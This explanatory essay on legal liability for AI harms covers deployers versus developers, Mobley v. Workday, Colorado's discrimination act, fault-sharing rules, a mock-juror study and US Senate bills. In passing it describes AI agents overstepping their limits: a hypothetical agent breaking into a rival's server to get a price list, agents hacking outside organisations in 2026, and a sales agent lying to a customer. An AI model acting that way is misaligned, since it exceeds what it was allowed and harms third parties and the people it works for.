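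Pi and colleagues advise people to argue about fair procedure as well as accuracy. Teachers in Houston did this when their school district judged them by a secret scoring formula, arguing that the district had denied them any real chance to check their scores. They won a favourable settlement without having to prove the formula was wrong. A rejected job applicant can't make the same constitutional argument against a private employer, because the American guarantee of due process generally binds only the government.

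## Who should bear the loss, and should liability depend on fault?

A patient whose hospital missed her tumour may prove that bad software was involved, but the hospital and the software company may still blame each other. Courts and legislatures have to decide how much each should pay, what happens if one of them has no money, and who bears the loss when neither was careless.

### The case for the deployer and the case for the developer

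The deployer chooses to use the software on people and earns or saves money by doing so. It can test the software on its own patients, change the score that triggers an alarm, or switch the software off. It is also the firm the affected person deals with. A rejected applicant who had to sue the developer would first have to identify it.

The developer knows more about the model than its customers do, and a single repair reaches all of them. Suppose a developer could fix a fault in a scan-reading tool for €200,000, while each of 100 hospitals could work around it for €10,000. The hospitals would spend €1 million in total, five times what the developer would, so it makes sense for the developer to bear the cost of the fault. The developer can also spread the cost of injuries across all its customers.

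The developer and the deployer should often pay for different mistakes. Hospitals couldn't fix the flawed inputs of Epic's first sepsis model, for example, but each could choose its own alarm setting. A court that can separate such mistakes can hold each firm liable for its own.

Hospitals and suppliers can also share the cost by contract. If the law makes the hospital pay, the hospital can demand a lower price or a promise of reimbursement from the supplier. This works only if the hospital understands the risk and is an important enough customer for the supplier to agree.

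### Why developers of general-purpose models seldom owe a duty

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks the developer of a specialised tool may owe a duty to people it never meets. According to A&O Shearman, the maker of a scan-reading tool may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. The developer of the underlying general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. Such a model has so many uses that a claimant may be unable to show that the developer should have foreseen the one that caused the harm.

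That reasoning is much weaker if the developer advertises its model for medicine or recruitment, since it can hardly call those uses unforeseeable. And if developers owe no duty for uses that nobody has tested enough, they have little legal reason to test them.

Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the Taskforce takes a stricter view of harm that AI causes by acting autonomously, for developers as well as deployers. But the Taskforce's view of misuse is most lenient for general-purpose AI, and agents running on frontier models are both autonomous and general-purpose. If a user tells an agent to get a rival's price list "however you can" and it breaks into the rival's server, a court could treat the break-in as the agent's own act or as the user's misuse, and the developer's liability may depend on which.

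The Taskforce also suggests that an application developer that has sent out updates to deal with risks is more likely to have taken on a duty. A&O Shearman warn that developers may stop sending fixes to avoid liability. They expect other concerns to outweigh that incentive, since withholding a fix makes an injury more likely and could itself be a breach if a court finds a duty anyway.

### The squeezed middle

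If model developers seldom owe a duty, claimants will more often bring claims against the firms that build applications and the organisations that use them. A&O Shearman calls these firms the "squeezed middle" because they may be unable to pass a loss up or down the supply chain.

Suppose a start-up builds a scan-reading tool on another company's model and agrees to reimburse the hospital that buys the tool for up to €1 million. The start-up's contract with the model's developer limits any claim to one year's fees, which are €20,000. A fault in the model injures a patient, and the hospital pays her €300,000. The start-up owes the hospital €300,000 but can recover only €20,000 from the developer, so it loses €280,000 through a fault in a model it didn't build. If the start-up goes bankrupt, the hospital bears the loss.

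The patient isn't a party to these contracts, so they don't reduce what she can claim, but they affect which firms still have money when she claims. In England, a contract can also limit or exclude a firm's right to claim a contribution from another firm that was liable.

### Workday as the employers' agent

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether job applicants can sue the software vendor instead of the employers that rejected them. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none. He sued the company in 2023. Federal discrimination statutes bind employers and their agents, so his lawyers argued that employers had made Workday their agent by letting its software screen applicants.

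In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to proceed with the argument that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. She reasoned that employers had allegedly given Workday a traditional part of their own job, rejecting some applicants and moving others forward, whereas an employer that sorts applicants in a spreadsheet does not hand that job to the spreadsheet's maker. She was also concerned that if agents weren't liable, a vendor could deliberately design a tool to reject certain applicants without telling employers, and nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination. Lin rejected a second theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it found workers for employers.

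By December 2026 no court had decided whether Workday really was an agent or whether its tools discriminated, and the hearing in March 2027 is not due to settle either question.

If the agency theory succeeds, one lawsuit can cover people who applied to many employers. Otherwise each applicant may have to sue every employer separately, and few would find that worthwhile. The theory is weakest on the question of control. An agent normally acts under its principal's direction, while Workday says it only supplies features for employers to switch on and configure. If the evidence supports that, Workday will look more like a toolmaker than an agent.

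### Colorado's rules on fault and indemnities

Colorado has dealt with part of this problem for claims under its own discrimination laws. Section 6-1-1707 of the act its legislature passed in May allows courts to hold either a developer or a deployer liable for discrimination in a consequential decision if covered software materially influenced it. An applicant therefore shouldn't need to prove that the vendor was the employer's agent. The court must divide fault between the firms according to how much each contributed to the violation. The section doesn't change federal claims such as Mobley's.

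A developer is liable only if the deployer used the software in a way that the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". Because any one of these is enough, a vendor that advertises a chatbot for ranking job applicants probably can't avoid liability by forbidding that use in the small print. But a vendor that sells software for planning shifts isn't liable under the section if an employer uses it to choose whom to hire.

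Companies often sign indemnities, which are promises to cover each other's legal liabilities. Section 6-1-1707 makes an indemnity void if it protects a firm from damages for its own part in unlawful discrimination. A large vendor therefore can't make a small employer pay for bias in the vendor's tool. However, a developer can still rely on a customer's indemnity if the customer used the software in an unintended way and the developer had supplied the documentation the act requires, including known limitations, harmful uses and instructions for human review.

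The main argument for the ban is that a firm has less reason to prevent discrimination if someone else will pay for it. But some indemnities help the people affected. A rich vendor that trusts its product might offer to cover all discrimination claims against a small employer, so that an applicant who wins her claim would be paid. The section appears to void that promise where the employer was at fault. It lets both firms buy insurance, which may partly replace the vendor's promise.

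### When one firm cannot pay

Under several liability, each defendant pays only for its own percentage of the fault, so a claimant may not recover the full sum if one of the firms is insolvent. Under joint and several liability, the claimant can collect the full sum from any defendant at fault, and that defendant can then try to recover the others' shares.

Suppose a claimant suffers €100,000 of damage. The deployer was 70% at fault but is insolvent with no assets left, and the developer was 30% at fault and can pay.

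| Rule | Developer pays | Claimant receives | Claimant's uncompensated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | €30,000 | €30,000 | €70,000 |
| Joint and several liability | €100,000 | €100,000 | €0 |
| Joint and several liability only for a defendant at least 51% at fault | €30,000 | €30,000 | €70,000 |

Some American states use a compromise like the one in the last row, but it doesn't help this claimant because the only defendant with money falls below the threshold. Colorado has generally applied several liability to injury claims since 1986, and section 6-1-1707 creates no joint and several liability beyond what existing law permits. English courts generally hold wrongdoers jointly and severally liable when they cause the same indivisible injury.

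It seems fairer for a careless developer to bear the insolvent deployer's €70,000 than for a claimant who did nothing wrong to bear it. The developer could also have asked whether its customer was insured. But a developer that was only 1% at fault could have to pay everything, so it might refuse to sell to small clinics and charities, whose finances it can't easily check.

### Whom mock jurors blame

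American juries often decide each party's percentage of fault. Some jurors may want to blame the AI itself, which has no money and can't be a defendant. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 Americans two of four written scenarios each. The scenarios involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a dangerous weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business files. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI. They then learned that an AI can't legally bear fault and divided the fault again among the other three.

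Among the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both scenarios, 69 (36%) blamed the AI at least once. In 71 of the 97 answers in which they had blamed the AI (73%), they gave some of that blame to the victim or the user when they could no longer assign it to the AI.

That percentage overstates the problem. One participant gave the victim 10% of the fault, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Dropping the AI and scaling up the other shares gives about 12%, 47% and 41%, so the victim's share rises even though the participant's opinion of her hasn't changed. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for this, extra blame moved to the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers (27%). Another participant started with the same four figures but then raised the victim's share to 25% and cut the company's to 30%. If the damage were €100,000, this change would cost the victim €15,000.

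Some participants may simply have had second thoughts, which the experiment couldn't check because no group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list. Participants also answered alone, whereas real jurors argue with one another. Nguyen and colleagues left out a separate developer because they expect developers and deployers to settle their shares by contract, so the experiment doesn't show how jurors would divide fault between a hospital and its software supplier.

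In a final round, some participants learned a rule under which a small change in fault could greatly change who paid. A calculator showed them the financial result as they adjusted the percentages of fault. Few seem to have manipulated the percentages to change who paid. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the rule's threshold, compared with 3 of 131 from participants who had not seen such a rule. One person raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, and justified this by assuming that the company had given an assurance not mentioned in the scenario.

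Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI, and argue that jurors are unlikely to invent fault to trigger it. The small number of crossings supports that argument, but the estimates are imprecise. For the 51% rule, the results are compatible with anything from a 1-percentage-point fall in findings that favour the victim to a 15-point rise. The proposal also does not help a victim when the AI's blame moves only to her, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers.

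### Accidents that reasonable care would not prevent

Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, raises the possibility that reasonable care can't remove the risk of AI agents harming third parties. The main liability rules differ in who pays for such an accident:

| Rule | Who pays if the firms took reasonable care |
|---|---|
| Negligence | The injured person |
| Strict liability for defective products | The developer, if the product was defective |
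| Strict liability for running the system | The deployer |
| Employer-style liability | The deployer, if the AI's act would have been wrongful in an employee |
| Compulsory liability insurance | The insurer, but only if one of the rules above makes its customer liable |
| Compulsory no-fault insurance | The insurer, funded by premiums |

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for foundation models, partly because it takes better account of benefits that a company creates but can't charge for. Suppose an operator's delivery robots would cause pedestrians €500,000 of injuries a year without precautions. Spending €200,000 on precautions prevents €300,000 of that harm and leaves €200,000, and no further precaution is worth its cost under the Hand formula. The operator earns €300,000 a year before paying for precautions or injuries.

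Suppose a company's delivery robots earn €300,000 a year, and it spends €200,000 on precautions, but the robots still cause €200,000 in injuries to pedestrians. Under negligence, the company keeps €100,000 and the pedestrians bear the cost of their injuries. Under strict liability, it takes the same precautions but must also pay for the injuries, so it loses €100,000 a year and shuts down. If nobody else benefits from the robots, that is the right outcome, because they cost €400,000 and produce €300,000. But if they also replace vans, and so save the neighbourhood €150,000 a year in pollution and accidents, they are worth €50,000 more than they cost, and the company would still shut down under strict liability.

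One objection to sparing the operator liability is that injured pedestrians would bear the losses while the whole neighbourhood gets cleaner air. A city that wants the robots could subsidise them and still make the operator compensate anyone they hit. The same approach may be difficult for foundation models, because their benefits are spread over many industries and countries.

The best-known defence of strict liability is Justice Traynor's argument in *Escola* (1944), a case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. Nguyen and colleagues recall his claim that injuries could be "insured by the manufacturer and distributed among the public". A small addition to the price of every bottle is easier to bear than one person's medical bills. The European Union's Product Liability Directive applies the same principle to software.

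Strict liability works less well for decisions than for physical injuries. An employer with 20 vacancies and 2,000 applicants has to reject 1,980, so a rejection isn't an accident the way a broken leg is. To decide which applicants deserve compensation, a court would have to ask whether the software should have ranked them higher, which is close to asking whether somebody made a careless mistake.

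Employer-style liability would treat an AI agent like an employee. If a company's sales agent lied to a customer, the company would pay even if it had chosen and supervised the agent carefully. The strongest argument for this rule is that a company shouldn't be able to shed liability by replacing an employee with software. The rule could also stop blame from shifting to victims. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% passed the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability.

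But a court would have to decide what counts as wrongful conduct by software. Lying and theft are fairly easy to recognise. It is harder to judge a diagnostic tool that misses a tumour most doctors would spot but finds others they would miss. If the court compares each error with what a careful doctor would have done, a hospital could pay more compensation after adopting a tool that makes fewer mistakes overall.

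Compulsory liability insurance mainly solves the problem of insolvency. In the example of €100,000 of damage, the deployer's insurer would pay €70,000 and the developer €30,000, so the claimant would recover everything even under several liability. No-fault insurance also spares the injured person a dispute over software. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving vehicle must pay when the vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can then pursue whoever was responsible.

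Insurers need to know how often harm occurs, but nobody knows this for most uses of AI. They also prefer customers who don't all suffer losses at once, but a fault in a popular model could affect thousands of deployers on the same day. If insurers can't distinguish careful deployers from careless ones, they will charge both the same, and insurance will weaken the incentive to take care. Some insurers are already cautious. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

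For physical injuries, strict liability backed by compulsory insurance still looks better than negligence. The injured person gets paid, and the deployer's insurer, which has the money and expertise to investigate, can recover the cost from the developer if the product was defective. For decisions about jobs or credit, liability probably has to depend on fault or on breach of a statute.

Ramakrishnan also points out that fear of liability can discourage frontier developers from looking for risks or disclosing them, and none of these rules removes that problem. He therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work before harm occurs.

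### Proposals in the US Senate

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025). It would make developers liable for careless design and inadequate warnings, and strictly liable for products that are defective and unreasonably dangerous. The bill defines harm to include financial and reputational injury, so it could cover losses that negligence law mostly does not cover. Individuals could sue, alone or as a class.

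Even under strict liability, a claimant who blames the design would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. She may therefore lose if every available model makes the same kind of error.

Deployers would face fairly limited liability. A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. A hospital that used a tool as intended but never tested it would have done neither, though a patient could probably still sue it for negligence under state law. If the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could have to pay in its place. This would protect claimants who could not recover from the developer, but it could be expensive for a small clinic.

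The bill is less clear about what a claimant can recover when the deployer is insolvent. If both firms contributed to the harm, it would make each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability normally means liability for the whole harm, but the bill refers only to a portion, so a court could award the claimant in the earlier example either €30,000 or €100,000.

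Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act and another of Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. The AI LEAD Act went to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and wtfvote.us' tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, lists no later action.

Hawley returned to the subject after AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026. At a hearing on 30 September, he argued that the makers of a recklessly designed agent should be held responsible if it shuts down a hospital's emergency room or a bank. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), most of his Republican colleagues on the panel put more weight on competing with China. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, told the senators that existing tort law could adapt to such cases but that criminal hacking laws may fail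 because they require proof of intent. He urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

The bill that Hawley then introduced with Chris Murphy, a Democrat, doesn't go that far. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to install reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack.

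The test for developers is close to ordinary negligence, which is a low threshold for a crime. The bill could help a company in Hugging Face's position, because the hacking statute it would amend already lets victims recover the cost of investigating and repairing a break-in. The bill would not help a patient or job applicant who is wrongly assessed by software.

Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act in October to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). All these proposals lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Hawley would then need a new partner for the AI LEAD Act, because Durbin is retiring.
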